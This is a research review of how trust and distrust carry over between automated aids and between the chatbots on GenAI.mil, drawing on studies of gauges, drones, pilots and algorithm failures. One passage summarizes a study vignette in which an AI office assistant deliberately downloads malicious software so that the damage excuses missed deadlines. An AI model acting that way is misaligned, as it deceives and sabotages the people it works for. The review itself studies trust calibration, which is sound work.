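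Factory managers have long faced the same choice with parts from different suppliers. Baudin (2017) describes how W. Edwards Deming, an American authority on quality control, proposed the same break-even rule for them. The officer's break-even point is an error rate of about 8 percent. In the worked example, A's estimated error rate is 7 percent, just below that point. B's is 8 percent if the tools are alike, so it hardly matters whether the officer checks its answers. If the tools are unlike, B's estimated rate is 19 percent, and the officer should check all its answers.

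Carrying trust from one tool to another does no harm if the officer stays on the correct side of that threshold. *Counting the Bandages* (2026), a study of the time that AI saves, includes a review task in which a full check takes 27 minutes and a missed error wastes 10 hours. Full checking saves time once more than 4.5 percent of drafts are wrong. Error rates of 5 percent and 25 percent are both above that, so a reviewer who confused two tools with those rates would still be right to check both fully. Misplaced trust does most damage on routine work with moderate stakes, where one tool's output needs a light check and the other's needs a thorough one.

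An officer can also do the right amount of checking but check the wrong answers. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) separates two losses for a person choosing between their own judgment and an AI system's: relying on the system too much or too little overall, and failing to tell the cases where it is better from those where it is worse. The same split applies to two chatbots. If the officer has 100 answers from each tool and time for 100 checks, checking all of B's answers lets A's 5 errors through, while checking 50 from each tool lets through about 15. *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004), a review of how people come to rely on machines, calls the second problem poor resolution, meaning that large differences in what the machines can do produce only small differences in trust.

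### How alike are the tools?

The officer's estimate depends mostly on D, and published tests suggest that D varies a great deal from task to task. *DEPART* (Uppadhyay, Kodali and colleagues, 2026) tested seven open-weight models, whose files anyone can download, in dozens of languages. On knowledge tests, the models typically differed by about 15 percentage points, which corresponds to a D of 0.022, more than twice the value in the "unlike" column. On reasoning tests, differences in the models' general quality were only about 6 points, while differences specific to one model on one test were about 12. A good result on one reasoning test was therefore weak evidence of how the same model would do on the next. These seven models ranged from very small to large, so three leading commercial products probably differ less. But even leading models can be alike on one task and unlike on another.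 Their scores on multiple-choice questions about the law of war were nearly the same, while the number of wrong answers from memory ranged from about 5 to 22 per hundred.

Models with similar average accuracy can differ widely on a single task. *The Checking Problem* (2026), a study of AI in regulated firms, compared four models on a set of office workflows. Their overall accuracy was between 93 and 97 percent, and judged by that alone they would be interchangeable. But on one workflow, reconciling statements, three of them scored between 92 and 99 percent and the fourth scored 32 percent. The fourth model did no better than chance when asked whether a statement reconciled, so someone who tried it once with that yes-or-no question had an even chance of getting a correct answer. It gave the correct size of the discrepancy far less often.

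However, models that do well on one benchmark usually do well on others. *One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026) analyzed 96 model configurations with scores on all of 12 benchmarks and found that a single overall score accounted for 79 percent of the variation. Much of this reflects progress over time, since release date alone explained about half of the differences in Zhu's main measure of general ability. The release date of a tool or its model is thus a useful clue for someone who has not tried it, like the uranium readings in Gelman's counties. But several separate abilities predicted a model's score on a left-out test slightly better than one overall score did. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) found that the share of variation explained by one general factor fell from 92 percent to 64 percent as reasoning models arrived, though those figures come from eight and four models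 respectively, far too few to establish a trend. Even if benchmark scores are strongly correlated, a tool can still fail completely at the one office task the officer needs to know about.

### What should carry over and what should not

Lee and See distinguish several grounds for trusting a machine, including performance, which is its record of achieving what the user wants, and process, which is how it works and whether that suits the situation. The chatbots on GenAI.mil work by broadly the same process, so most of what the officer learns about the process on one of them applies to the others, but the officer has to learn each chatbot's record separately.

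The most valuable lesson about process is that fluent, confident text can be false. An officer who has caught Gemini inventing a paragraph number should expect that ChatGPT Mil and Grok can invent one too. Any of these tools can also cite a real document that does not support the sentence attached to it, or answer differently when asked the same question again. Checking skills also carry over, so someone who has learned where to find the current edition of a regulation can check any chatbot's answer against it.

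Knowing where one tool went wrong can also help with checking another. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compared the mistakes of hundreds of models on multiple-choice tests and found that when two models were both wrong, they often chose the same wrong answer. This happened more often among accurate models and among those with shared characteristics. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) found signs of the same pattern between an OpenAI model and several Claude models. All four models in that comparison missed 6 of 46 difficult science questions, but that set is too small to establish how common such shared errors are. If Tool A has misread an awkward exception in a regulation, the officer has good reason to check how Tool B handles the same exception.

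The officer still can't tell from this how often B makes mistakes. Error rates are specific to a tool and a task, and should carry over only as far as the formula allows. Refusal habits should carry over even less, because each vendor decides separately on training, filters and contracts, and the public models differed greatly on the veterans' military questions. Citation quality depends heavily on which documents a tool searches and how its software passes them to the model.

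The same question comes up when a vendor updates a single tool. Lee and See use the term temporal specificity for trust that follows changes in a machine's capability over time. When a vendor replaces the model behind Tool A, the officer can treat the old version as A in the formula and the new one as B. They should keep relying on what they know about the interface and the document search if those have not changed, and recheck a few answers on the tasks that matter.

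### What the officer cannot calculate

The officer has no given value for D and cannot estimate it well from the tools on the page. Even if they knew the exact accuracy of all three chatbots on a task, they could learn little from three numbers about how much such tools vary in general. If the differences follow a bell curve, a 95 percent confidence interval for the typical difference would run from about half the observed spread to about six times it. The formula still shows which assumption matters, but if someone puts B at "0.81", that figure comes mostly from their guesses about V and D.

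The formula also uses one accuracy value per tool, but the officer would need separate values of accuracy and D for each kind of task. A's 95 correct answers may all have come from easy questions about familiar regulations. If so, they are weak evidence even of A's own accuracy on harder questions.

The officer's own checks may also make a tool look more accurate than it is. *Delegation and Verification Under AI* (2026), a mathematical study of how workers use AI, assumes that people find the obvious errors first and that deeper checks, such as redoing the work or consulting an expert, take progressively more effort. In the review task in *Counting the Bandages*, an AI reviewer caught the error in a faulty draft 32 percent of the time when it looked up one item and 48 percent of the time when it looked up three. It caught every error only when it looked up all nine. An officer who glances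 at A's answers may record 95 successes when the true number is much lower, then repeat that mistake when estimating how reliable B is.

When the officer doesn't know D, the best remedy is to check some of B's answers properly. With the "unlike" figures, about 15 checked answers should carry as much weight as the starting estimate of 0.81. If 11 of the 15 were correct, the officer should estimate B's accuracy on that task at about 77 percent, which makes checking every answer clearly worthwhile. At five minutes each, the 15 checks take an hour and a quarter.

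## What happens to trust when one of several automated aids is unreliable?

Experiments on this question began in the early 1990s, when Lee and Moray had people run a simulated pasteurization plant. Participants could control its three subsystems by hand or leave them to the automation. Two worked perfectly and the third sometimes failed to act. According to Lopez, Watkins and Pak (2022) in *Enhancing component-specific trust with consumer automated systems through humanness design*, the main result was that people's trust in one subsystem could change while their trust in the others stayed the same.

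This is tool-specific trust, which the automation literature calls component-specific trust. Most later researchers have instead found system-wide trust, in which people treat several aids as one unit with a single level of reliability. Its usual sign is the pull-down effect, in which people lose trust in a reliable aid because an aid beside it is unreliable.

Tool-specific trust corresponds to "no pooling" in the baseball example, and system-wide trust to "complete pooling". Partial pooling usually gives the best estimate, so the pull-down effect can be reasonable. It is a mistake when the person already has good evidence that the other aids work.

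### One bad gauge among two, four and eight

In *Using Multiple Imperfect Diagnostic Automation*, Keller and Rice (2009) had 36 people do a tracking task that simulated flying a drone while watching two gauges for signs of a system failure. Each gauge had its own automated aid, which participants could follow or ignore. The aids were right 100, 85 or 75 percent of the time, according to a later review of these experiments by Rice, Winter and colleagues (2016), *What Are the Predictors of System-Wide Trust Loss in Transportation Automation?* Participants trusted a perfect aid less when it was paired with a poor one, seemingly because they combined their experience of both into one overall estimate.

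This may not happen elsewhere. The sample was small and came from a single university, and the faulty aid made up half of the system. People busy flying a drone may also have little attention left to track the reliability of two aids separately.

In 2010, Rice and a colleague dropped the flying task and used four gauges, three of them with perfect aids. The imperfect aid again pulled down trust in the others. Geels, Rice and colleagues (2011), in *Applying the Reliance-Compliance Model to System-Wide Trust Theory in an Aviation Task*, also used four gauges, with aids that were right either 70 or 100 percent of the time. They gave some participants information about the aids and feedback on the results. This improved overall performance, but participants' rates of agreement with each aid still showed largely system-wide trust. This result is harder to justify than the first, because someone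 who knows that an aid is always right has no statistical reason to doubt it when another fails.

Tunstall, Geels-Blair and Rice (2013), in *Applying the Compliance-Reliance Model to System-Wide Trust Theory in an Aviation Task*, tested up to eight gauges. One aid was right 70 percent of the time and the other seven were always right. The researchers found that distrust spread to all seven. People who averaged the eight would rate the whole set about 96 percent reliable and lose very little trust in the good ones. People may therefore give a failure more weight than its share of the record, although averaging would also lower trust slightly.

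Tunstall and colleagues also varied the kind of error, so that the faulty aid raised false alarms for some participants and missed real failures for others. False alarms spread more distrust to the good aids. They made people less willing both to act on those aids' alarms and to leave a gauge alone while its aid was silent. One likely reason is that people who respond to a false alarm look at the gauge and see that nothing is wrong, whereas someone who trusts a silent aid may never look.

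### Drones with known error rates

Walliser, de Visser and Shaw (2016), in *Application of a System-Wide Trust Strategy when Supervising Multiple Autonomous Agents*, used a task closer to military work. Participants supervised four simulated drones whose software labeled vehicles as enemy or friendly. When one drone was inaccurate, participants rated the other three as less trustworthy, even though they were always right. Participants also checked more labels and spent longer checking them, yet were less accurate. These effects occurred even when participants had information about how well the drones performed.

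*Evaluating factors that affect trust calibration* (Shaw, 2022), the final report on an Air Force grant, appears to describe the same experiment. The 161 student participants could accept a label blindly or first look at a photograph for up to 2.5 seconds. The faulty drone was right 70 percent of the time. Some students learned each drone's accuracy in advance and received feedback after every response, while the others got neither.

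Students without this information trusted all four drones about equally and checked them about equally often. Those who had it rated the faulty drone clearly lower than the rest, but they identified targets only slightly better. If chatbot users behave the same way, publishing an error rate for each tool on GenAI.mil would change what staff think of the tools more than how well they use them.

Making the aids look different has not stopped one unreliable aid from lowering trust in the others. Lopez and colleagues describe a 2018 experiment by Kluck and others in which some participants supervised four drones that differed in color, wing shape and size. Their trust was still system-wide. They probably noticed the differences but thought of each as just another drone. Stronger cues may work better. When Lopez and colleagues gave each part of a simulated smart home its own voice assistant, the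 loss of trust stayed within one part.

### Does a good aid raise trust in a bad one?

The reverse effect matters more for chatbots, because in the earlier worked examples trusting a weak tool too much wasted far more time than trusting a strong one too little. Only one of these experiments tested the effect directly, and that experiment predates Keller and Rice's. *Moderators Of Trust And Reliance Across Multiple Decision Aids*, a doctoral dissertation (Ross, 2008), reports results from 329 people. Most of them watched two video feeds of an office building, looking for terrorists, unconscious civilians and bombs, while an aid for each feed recommended an answer. Each aid was right either 95 or 75 percent of the time, and participants did not know which. A control group worked without aids.

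Ross paired some aids with an equal and others with a better or worse one, so it is possible to see what the neighbor changed:

| | Beside an equal aid | Beside a different aid |
|---|---|---|
| Trust in the 95% aid, on a 9-point scale | 7.07 | 6.84 |
| Trust in the 75% aid, on a 9-point scale | 5.59 | 6.03 |
| Agreement with the 95% aid | 85% | 83% |
| Agreement with the 75% aid | 77% | 77% |

Only the second and third rows show statistically significant differences. Participants agreed with the good aid slightly less often when it appeared alongside a bad one, though they did not clearly trust it less. They said they trusted the bad aid more when it appeared alongside a good one, but they did not agree with it any more often. Both effects were about a quarter of a standard deviation, a measure of how much participants typically differed. The two-point drop in agreement was about one video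 clip out of 60.

The rise in trust came mostly from people who thought their aids were human. Ross told some participants that the recommendations came from two students, and in that group a reliable partner raised trust in an unreliable one by 0.59 standard deviations. The rise was 0.23 for two different types of robot and almost zero for two robots of the same type, and neither figure was statistically significant. The experiment therefore offers little evidence that a reliable machine raises trust in an unreliable one, but with about 33 people in each group, it could easily have missed a modest effect.

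Ross also found that people agreed with an aid's correct recommendation 95 percent of the time right after it had missed something, but only 80 percent of the time right after it had raised a false alarm. Among the aids that were right 75 percent of the time, the more obvious the error, the less often people agreed with the next recommendation. Tunstall and colleagues likewise found that false alarms did more damage than misses, but they did not test whether this was because false alarms are easier to notice.

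A small loss of trust can matter if it changes what a person does. In the earlier example, an officer who became only two points more doubtful of Tool A because of Tool B's mistakes would cross the break-even point and start checking everything Tool A wrote.

### What passengers count as one system

The effect is much larger when people know nothing about the other devices. Winter, Rice and Reid asked people to imagine a flight on which the oxygen masks dropped by mistake (*Using System-wide Trust Theory to Analyze Passenger Loss of Trust*). These people had less trust in the masks, autopilot, flaps, landing gear and video screen than a control group that read about a flight without the fault. In most cases, trust in the other devices fell nearly as far as trust in the masks.

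Rice and colleagues repeated the airline survey with 94 Americans, then gave another 120 a story about a rental car with a faulty low-fuel light. The second group also lost trust in other parts of the car, such as the power steering and antilock brakes. The published statistics imply that average trust across all five devices, including the one that failed, fell by about 1.5 standard deviations in the airline story and 1.4 in the car story. Ross's effects were a fraction of that size. In *Using System-Wide Trust Theory to Make Predictions About Trust in Transportation Automation*, Winter, Rice and colleagues used similar stories with 782 people in the United States and India and again found system-wide trust.

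These people may have been reasonable. The same airline maintains all the devices, even if they work independently, so a passenger with no other information could sensibly take a fault in the masks as a sign of careless maintenance. The surveys also had people rate five devices immediately after reading about one failure, which may have encouraged them to connect the failure with all five. Finally, people's written answers about an imaginary flight are a poor guide to what they would do in a cockpit.

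Rice and colleagues found only one personal characteristic that predicted who loses trust in the other devices: how negatively people said they feel when automation fails. It explained 21 percent of the variation in the airline survey and 18 percent in the car survey. Age, income, education and experience with automation did not predict the loss of trust. The researchers suggest that the effect may be partly emotional. But they asked about these feelings after the trust ratings, so people who had just given low ratings may have reported more negative feelings to match.

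How far distrust spreads also depends on what people regard as part of the system. *System-Wide Trust* (2022) reports a study in which people rated six automated components and six human crew members. It measured how similar these seemed and how closely related their functions seemed. Both measures predicted how much trust fell, but they overlapped so much that the study can't show which one matters. By either measure, the three chatbots on GenAI.mil should be very prone to the pull-down effect, since they do much the same job and appear on the same page.

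People can see automated aids as separate and as one system at the same time. In *Swift Trust in Mobile Ad Hoc Human-Robot Teams* (2024), participants who worked with a blue robot and a red one came to prefer one of them but also thought of the two as a single system. An officer could likewise have a favorite chatbot and still lose some trust in it when another one fails.

### The fighter pilots

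Joseph Lyons of the Air Force Research Laboratory suspected that results from students and simple tasks might not apply to real operators. He and four colleagues tested 13 experienced fighter pilots, some retired and some still flying, in a realistic cockpit simulator. *Study on fighter pilots and drone swarms sheds light on the dynamics* (Dolan, 2024) reports that each pilot flew six scenarios with four simulated drones and had to watch them for errors, report anything unusual and choose one to strike a ground target.

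In four of the six scenarios, one of the four drones made errors. In the other two, all four were reliable. Each pilot judged 4 faulty drones, 12 good ones that flew with a faulty one, and 8 good ones in a faultless group. If the pilots had used system-wide trust, they should have trusted the 12 good drones that flew with a faulty one less than the 8 that did not. Lyons and colleagues found no significant drop. The pilots largely limited their distrust to the faulty drone, though dealing with that drone took more mental effort.

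Lyons and colleagues attribute this to the pilots' expertise, which is plausible. Someone who has spent years flying in formation knows what a wrong maneuver looks like and is used to judging individual aircraft. But unlike the students, the pilots were also in a realistic setting, and their job was to find and report errors, so they had to connect each error with a particular drone. Shaw's students, who had no special expertise, also rated the faulty drone separately once they knew which one it was. Separating these explanations would require testing novices in the same simulator or giving pilots the gauge task.

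The study may also have missed a small pull-down effect among the pilots. With 13 people, a simple comparison of each person's two averages has an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference of about 0.85 standard deviations, but only about a one-in-six chance of detecting a difference of 0.3. The actual odds were somewhat better because each pilot judged 20 good drones, which makes the averages steadier. The study is therefore decent evidence that pilots do not lose trust on the scale seen in the airline surveys, but it provides little evidence for or against an effect as small as Ross's. Lyons called the sample "pretty small" and said that others need to replicate the result.

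No replication with pilots or other military operators appears to have been published. The closest work is *The Effect of Asset Degradation on Trust in Swarms*, by Capiola, Hamdan and colleagues including Lyons (2024), which first appeared in 2022, before the pilot study. It reports an online study of robot swarms, in which each robot coordinates its movements with its nearest neighbors. As more robots degraded, people became less willing to rely on the swarm, even after the researchers accounted for how many targets it found.

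Capiola and colleagues take this as support for system-wide trust, but it does not contradict the pilot study. Robots in a swarm depend on one another, so a fault in one can affect the rest. Participants also judged the swarm as a whole, whereas the pilots judged each drone.

### From gauges to chatbots

Gauge experiments are a good model of one part of the officer's problem. Several aids do similar jobs, one is worse than the others, and the person has to remember which. If Grok invents a paragraph number, the officer may well start to doubt Gemini too. The risk is probably greater if the officer remembers only that "GenAI" got it wrong. The pilots' result suggests that one way to protect against this is to recognize an error and note which tool made it. An officer who knows the transportation regulation well can do both, but a new clerk may not be able to.

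However, a participant who checks a gauge can find out within seconds whether it has failed, while the officer may send off a transportation request with the wrong paragraph number and hear about it weeks later, or never. An error that nobody notices can't lower anyone's trust in the tool that made it, let alone in the tools beside it. A refusal from ChatGPT Mil might therefore harm the officer's trust in Gemini more than a made-up citation would, much as false alarms did more harm than misses, though nobody has tested this.

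Each aid in the gauge studies also did one narrow task at a fixed level of accuracy. A chatbot does many tasks, so an officer who judges each chatbot separately could still let one chatbot's bad citations lower their trust in its summaries.

Participants also couldn't avoid the aids. Every gauge had its own, so even someone who had lost trust in all of them kept seeing recommendations from the good ones and could change their mind. But a chatbot user who stops using the whole platform after a bad week gets no more evidence about any of the tools, so a pull-down effect that was small and temporary in the laboratory could last much longer in an office.

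Finally, participants in these experiments met all their aids at about the same time, but GenAI.mil users had almost nine months with Gemini before the other two arrived. An officer who has properly checked several hundred of Gemini's answers should hardly change their opinion of it when Grok makes a mistake. Most users have checked far fewer, so a new tool's early mistakes could change their opinion of Gemini more.

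## Do people judge one AI system by another?

People who read about one AI system's failure expect other AI systems to fail as well, and in most experiments they expect this more strongly than they expect one person to repeat another's mistake. These experiments measured what people say, mostly about systems they have never used. There is less evidence on whether people then behave differently, and less still on whether a good experience with one system raises trust in another. No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have tested whether trust or distrust carries over between named chatbots, such as Gemini and ChatGPT. Any conclusion about the officer on GenAI.mil is therefore an inference from studies of other systems.

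### When one AI system makes a mistake

*Algorithmic Transference*, by Longoni, Cian and Kyung, reports 13 studies with 3,724 people, all with hypotheses and methods registered in advance. In the first, participants read a news article about a disabled woman in Arkansas whose home care fell from 56 hours a week to 32. Some read that an algorithm had recalculated her hours, and others that a person had. They then rated how likely another algorithm, or another person, was to make wrong calculations in Kentucky. On a scale from 1 to 7, the average rating was 5.32 for the algorithm and 4.84 for the person. The researchers use the term "algorithmic transference" for this tendency to generalize more from an algorithm's failure than from a person's.

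The gap was about a third of a standard deviation. It was almost the same in a nationally representative sample and among people who worked or had trained in computing. In another study, people who scored high on a 16-question test of AI knowledge generalized as much as those who scored low. An officer who understands how language models work may be as prone to the effect as a colleague who doesn't.

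Longoni and colleagues think the cause is that people see algorithms as all alike. Participants agreed more strongly that the algorithms doing such work resemble one another than that the people doing it do, and this difference accounted statistically for about 70 percent of the gap. To test the explanation, the researchers told some participants that states use different contractors and that the algorithms therefore have very little in common. Others read an equivalent note about people. These are the average ratings of how likely the next one was to make mistakes:

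| | Next algorithm | Next person |
|---|---|---|
| No note | 5.28 | 4.39 |
| Note that they have little in common | 4.64 | 4.45 |

With the note, the gap between algorithms and people shrank and was no longer statistically significant. The note hardly changed the ratings of people, presumably because participants already assumed people vary.

The main weakness of these studies is that every participant read about a failure before giving a rating, so we can't tell how much the news changed their opinions. Some may always have thought that algorithms are worse than people at calculating benefits. The effect of the note suggests that this isn't the whole explanation, since people who dislike algorithms would have little reason to judge them less harshly after learning that they come from different contractors. But the note was heavy-handed, and some participants may have given the answer they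 thought was expected.

The ratings also can't show that people generalize too much. A 5 on a seven-point scale is not a probability, so there is no correct value to compare it with. Some transfer is reasonable when systems are similar, and the chatbots on GenAI.mil probably have more in common than benefits software from different state contractors does.

Two of the other studies come closer to the officer's situation. In one, the second algorithm only assisted a person who made the final decision. Participants rated the chance of a mistake at 4.30, down from 5.39 and about the same as for a person working alone. Longoni and colleagues conclude that human oversight eliminates the transfer. A simpler explanation is that participants expected the person to catch some of the algorithm's errors. If so, they might have trusted the algorithm itself no more than before.

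The other study compared how much a failure carried over between algorithms, between people and between brands. Participants read about a failure and then rated the next algorithm, person or brand. The ratings were 5.14 for the algorithm, 4.46 for the person and 4.21 for the brand, with higher ratings meaning that the failure carried over more. This might mean that an error by Grok damages trust in Gemini less when people blame Grok than when they blame AI. However, participants mostly blamed the brand's failure on human decisions, while an officer who finds an invented paragraph number knows that software wrote it, so the brand result may not apply to chatbots.

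In four experiments for *Once One Fails, All Are Suspect*, Dai, Wang and colleagues (2026) also found that people generalize more from AI errors than from comparable human ones. They attribute this instead to people seeing AI as inflexible and unable to learn from its errors. Both explanations could be true, but they suggest different remedies. Explaining how chatbots differ should help if the officer thinks they are all the same. If the officer thinks a chatbot will make the same mistake forever, it would help more to explain that vendors replace the models, as Google did several times in the spring of 2026. The officer would be partly right, though, because correcting a chatbot in one conversation usually doesn't change the underlying model.

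Both sets of experiments compare AI with people. *One Bad Apple* (Richardson, Sachin and Schecter, 2024), a short conference paper, instead examines whether watching one algorithm perform badly discourages people from using other, unrelated algorithms. Participants worked on several tasks with algorithmic help. According to Biswas and colleagues, poor performance by one system made people less willing to use the others. Richardson and colleagues propose that the effect works through "human-AI collective efficacy," roughly a person's belief that people and algorithms can do a job well together. That idea fits an officer who has a bad week with Grok and concludes that AI doesn't work for the team, without having formed any particular opinion of Gemini.

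Not everyone reacts to errors this way. *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025) asked users how chatbot hallucinations had affected their trust in language models. Forty-nine percent reported no change, 20 percent a minor drop and 31 percent a significant loss. Some in the last group had not known about hallucinations until the survey showed them one, and one person wrote that they now felt unsure about every answer AI had ever given them. Such self-reports are often unreliable, but they suggest that an average effect may combine many people who hardly react with some who react strongly. The strongest reactions may come from people who did not know that chatbots make these errors.

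### When an AI system does something wrong on purpose

Distrust can also spread after misconduct. In *The AI Double Standard*, Manoli, Pauketat and Anthis (2024) had people read about an office assistant who deliberately downloaded malicious software so that the damage would excuse missed deadlines. The assistant was either a chatbot or a person, and in a neutral version it downloaded ordinary software. Participants then rated how likely the assistant and others like it were to behave immorally.

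In the first study, with about 720 people, the story raised the rating of chatbot assistants in general from 2.74 to 3.93 on a seven-point scale, and that of human assistants in general from 2.67 to 3.49. The difference between the two increases was not statistically significant. In the second study, the assistant had a name, Ezal, and 684 people rated "AIs" and "humans" in general. The rating of AIs rose from 2.51 to 3.61, while that of humans changed little, from 4.05 to 4.15.

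Manoli and colleagues call this a double standard, but even after the misdeed, participants thought AIs in general were less likely than humans to behave immorally. Participants may also have had good reason to change their minds only about AIs. Everyone has met thousands of people, so one more bad person should barely change their view of people in general, but participants reported only moderate exposure to AI systems. In the partial-pooling formula, V, the uncertainty about the general level, was probably larger for AIs than for people.

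An invented paragraph number involves no such intent, so we can infer little about ordinary errors from these results. They are more relevant when a chatbot makes the news for deceiving its users or for sabotage like that in the story. An officer who reads such a report about one vendor's chatbot may well think worse of all three on the page.

### From one task to the next

Biswas and colleagues studied beliefs about an AI's accuracy that could rise or fall. Their 240 participants made 7,200 decisions with a simulated AI system, which was right 30 percent of the time at checking grammar, 60 percent at planning travel and 90 percent at answering questions about pictures. Participants did ten items of each task, with the tasks in random order. For each item, they either answered it themselves or let the AI answer. They then saw the correct answer and estimated how likely the AI was to get the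 next item right.

Personality could explain part of the carryover mentioned earlier (3 to 4 points in every 10), because people who give high numbers on one task tend to give them on another. People who scored one point higher on a five-point scale of general willingness to trust automation tended to start with expectations about 8 points higher. But the AI's actual accuracy on one task also predicted people's expectations on the next when the researchers left stated beliefs out of the calculation. The order of the tasks was random, so personality can't explain that result, and some of what people had just seen did carry over.

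The same problem would affect a survey of GenAI.mil users. If staff who trust Gemini also tended to trust Grok, the reason might be that some people trust software more than others do. This pattern would not prove that experience with Gemini had changed anyone's opinion of Grok.

People also updated their beliefs in the right direction after each answer, but only about half as far as they should have under Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability. Suppose the officer expects a new tool to be right 90 percent of the time and holds that belief about as firmly as if they had already checked ten answers. They then check ten real answers and find six correct. Under Bayes' rule, they should now expect 75 percent, but someone who updates half as far would still expect about 82 percent.

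The two findings suggest how unearned trust could last. The officer brings some confidence from the old tool to the new one, then gives too little weight to evidence that this confidence was misplaced. Unearned distrust could last for the same reason. These participants saw the correct answer every time, which the officer rarely does.

However, the participants used one system for three tasks, while the officer has three systems and may use them all for the same task, so applying the 3-to-4-point figure to GenAI.mil is guesswork. The carryover between chatbots might be smaller, because people can tell from the names and logos that these are separate products. It might be larger, because asking Gemini about a regulation is much more like asking Grok about one than checking grammar is like planning a trip.

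### Which successes and failures people notice

People who form one overall impression of an AI system may give too much weight to a few striking answers. *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023) found that people expect an AI system's different abilities to be closely linked, and that they keep expecting this after seeing evidence against it.

*Human Learning about AI* (Dreyfuss and Raux, 2024) argues that people judge AI by the standards they use for other people. If a colleague can't do simple arithmetic, it is sensible to doubt their statistics, and if they can solve a very hard problem, they can probably solve easy ones too. Dreyfuss and Raux tested this with 414 math problems from an international school test. ChatGPT 3.5 got 82 percent right and the average person 67 percent, but the problems people found hard were no harder for ChatGPT than the others. Participants still predicted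 it would do worse on them. They also lost more confidence when it failed an easy problem than a hard one, and gained more when it solved a hard problem than an easy one.

This way of thinking led some people to use AI for everything or nothing. In a second experiment, participants made 60 decisions about whether to give a problem to a person or to the AI, and learned after each one whether their choice had succeeded. People solved 78 percent of the easy problems and 23 percent of the hard ones, while the AI solved 66 percent of both, so the best policy was to give the easy problems to people and the hard ones to the AI. When the AI had a name and other human touches, 34 percent of participants were giving it every problem by the end, compared with 15 percent when the researchers presented it as a "black box." These percentages are rough because each group had fewer than 60 people.

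ChatGPT 3.5 is long out of date, but newer models still have uneven abilities. Suppose Grok miscounts the items on the officer's packing list. A clerk who couldn't count to 14 would be unfit for any paperwork, and the officer may judge Grok the same way and stop using it altogether. But a miscount is weak evidence of how well Grok finds the governing paragraph in a regulation, and even weaker evidence of how well Gemini does. An officer may also make the opposite mistake and stop checking ChatGPT Mil's paragraph numbers after watching it make sense of a difficult contract.

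People do not always generalize from one of a model's answers to another. In *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* (2024), Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan asked people how likely a language model was to answer one question correctly, showed them its answer to a second question, and then asked about the first again. For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, people did not change their prediction. They might, for example, take a good answer about college physics as a sign that the model can do elementary math, but draw no conclusion about Japanese literature. The researchers then looked for pairs that did change people's predictions, and collected 18,972 examples across 79 kinds of task.

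This seems to conflict with the carryover from grammar to travel planning in the experiment by Biswas and colleagues. But their participants had seen ten answers before moving on, while those of Vafa and colleagues had seen only one, which may shift a belief too little for anyone to report it. If the pattern also holds between tools, Grok's invented citation should make the officer doubt Gemini's citations much more than its summaries, which would be fairly sensible.

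Vafa and colleagues also used their data to predict which questions people would give to various models. When mistakes had serious consequences, larger and more capable models could do worse than smaller ones, because a brief exchange left people too confident about what else the models could do. An officer who tries a strong new chatbot for ten minutes and then gives it a task where errors are serious runs much the same risk.

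### How a tool gains trust it has not earned

All the evidence so far concerns trust that depends in some way on a system's performance. A chatbot can also gain trust before the officer has used it, and research on online shopping helps explain how. Stewart and Malaga (2003), in *Effects of Web-Based Groupings on Trust Transfer*, attribute trust transfer to a perceived association between two targets, such as two companies. They define trust as the belief that a target is honest, competent, benevolent and reliable.

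The theory comes from Stewart's *Trust Transfer on the World Wide Web* (2003), which studied how shoppers judge an unfamiliar online company when a website they trust links to it. In Stewart's model, trust carries over if shoppers think the two organizations interact or are similar. Trust in physical shops can also carry over to a company that sells online. Shoppers who trusted the website more were more willing to buy from it.

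GenAI.mil provides both kinds of association. The department signed agreements with all three vendors and put their tools on its own site. The chatbots are also similar to use, because the officer types a question into each and gets a fluent reply within seconds. Someone who has learned to work with Gemini will be comfortable using Grok within minutes, and could easily mistake that familiarity for knowledge of how often Grok is right.

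Some of the trust that comes from the host is deserved, since the department checked each tool's data security. But Stewart and Malaga's definition combines honesty, competence and reliability, and an officer who does the same may also trust the paragraph numbers because of that approval.

The tools listed alongside a chatbot may also affect how much people trust it. *Contrast and Assimilation Effects on Consumers’ Trust in Internet Companies* found that unfamiliar companies may gain trust when their links appear among links to familiar ones. A familiar company surrounded by unfamiliar ones may also gain trust by contrast, but only among inexperienced consumers. Many defense staff know ChatGPT from home and Gemini from months of work, so whichever tool they know least could benefit most from being listed with the others. This is speculation based on experiments with web shops. Those shoppers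 had little besides the links to go on, whereas an officer can check a dozen of a chatbot's answers in an hour, and those checks should soon matter more than which tools appear beside it.

Trust in a system can also come from colleagues. In *TIP*, Guo, Yang and Shi (2023) built a mathematical model in which a person's trust in a drone depends on direct experience of it and indirect experience through a partner. To test it, they had 15 pairs of people search for targets with two drones. The model matched participants' trust much better than a simpler baseline did. *Trust Propagation in Multi-Operator Multi-Autonomy (MOMA) Teams* (2025) compared pairs of friends with pairs of strangers, and trust in the drones spread between partners in both groups.

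For *Understanding the processes of trust and distrust contagion in Human–AI Teams*, Duan, Zhou and colleagues (2025) interviewed 36 people who had worked in three-member teams that included AI. Both trust and distrust in an AI teammate could spread, especially when the person or AI system passing it on seemed trustworthy. The interviews show how this can happen but not how often or how strongly. One chatbot's comments on another might therefore affect an officer's opinion of it, as a colleague's comments would.

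A colleague's word may be the best evidence the officer has on the first day. Someone who has checked 50 of Grok's answers about transportation regulations and found 12 wrong can save the officer several hours of testing. But a colleague's word can mislead when that person is trustworthy in general but has hardly used the tool, or doesn't say which tool and task they mean. Remarks like "the AI made up a regulation last week" or "the AI is great at this" could lower or raise the officer's trust in all three chatbots, even if the colleague meant only one.

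### Whether people act on it

Most of these studies measured ratings, which people can easily change without changing what they do. Longoni and colleagues came closer to measuring behavior by asking people whether they would apply for benefits if they needed them, though nobody actually applied. Some participants had read about an algorithm that failed, and others had read the same story about a person. The first group was less willing to apply to a state that used another algorithm than the second group was to apply to a state that used another person.

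Dreyfuss and Raux ran a field experiment with Dewey, a chatbot that answers questions about parenting. They showed about 900 current or expecting parents real conversations in which Dewey had misunderstood the question. All the answers were equally useless, but one group saw mistakes that a person might have made and the other saw stranger ones. For example, a person asked which baby car seat to buy might mistakenly explain where in the car to install one, but would be less likely to recommend a brand of baby food. Afterward, 39 percent of those who saw the stranger mistakes chose to receive a link to Dewey, compared with 49 percent of the others. Later, 1.3 percent of those who saw the stranger mistakes used Dewey, compared with 3.3 percent of the others. That is about 6 people against 15, so the difference in use is much weaker evidence than the difference in choosing the link.

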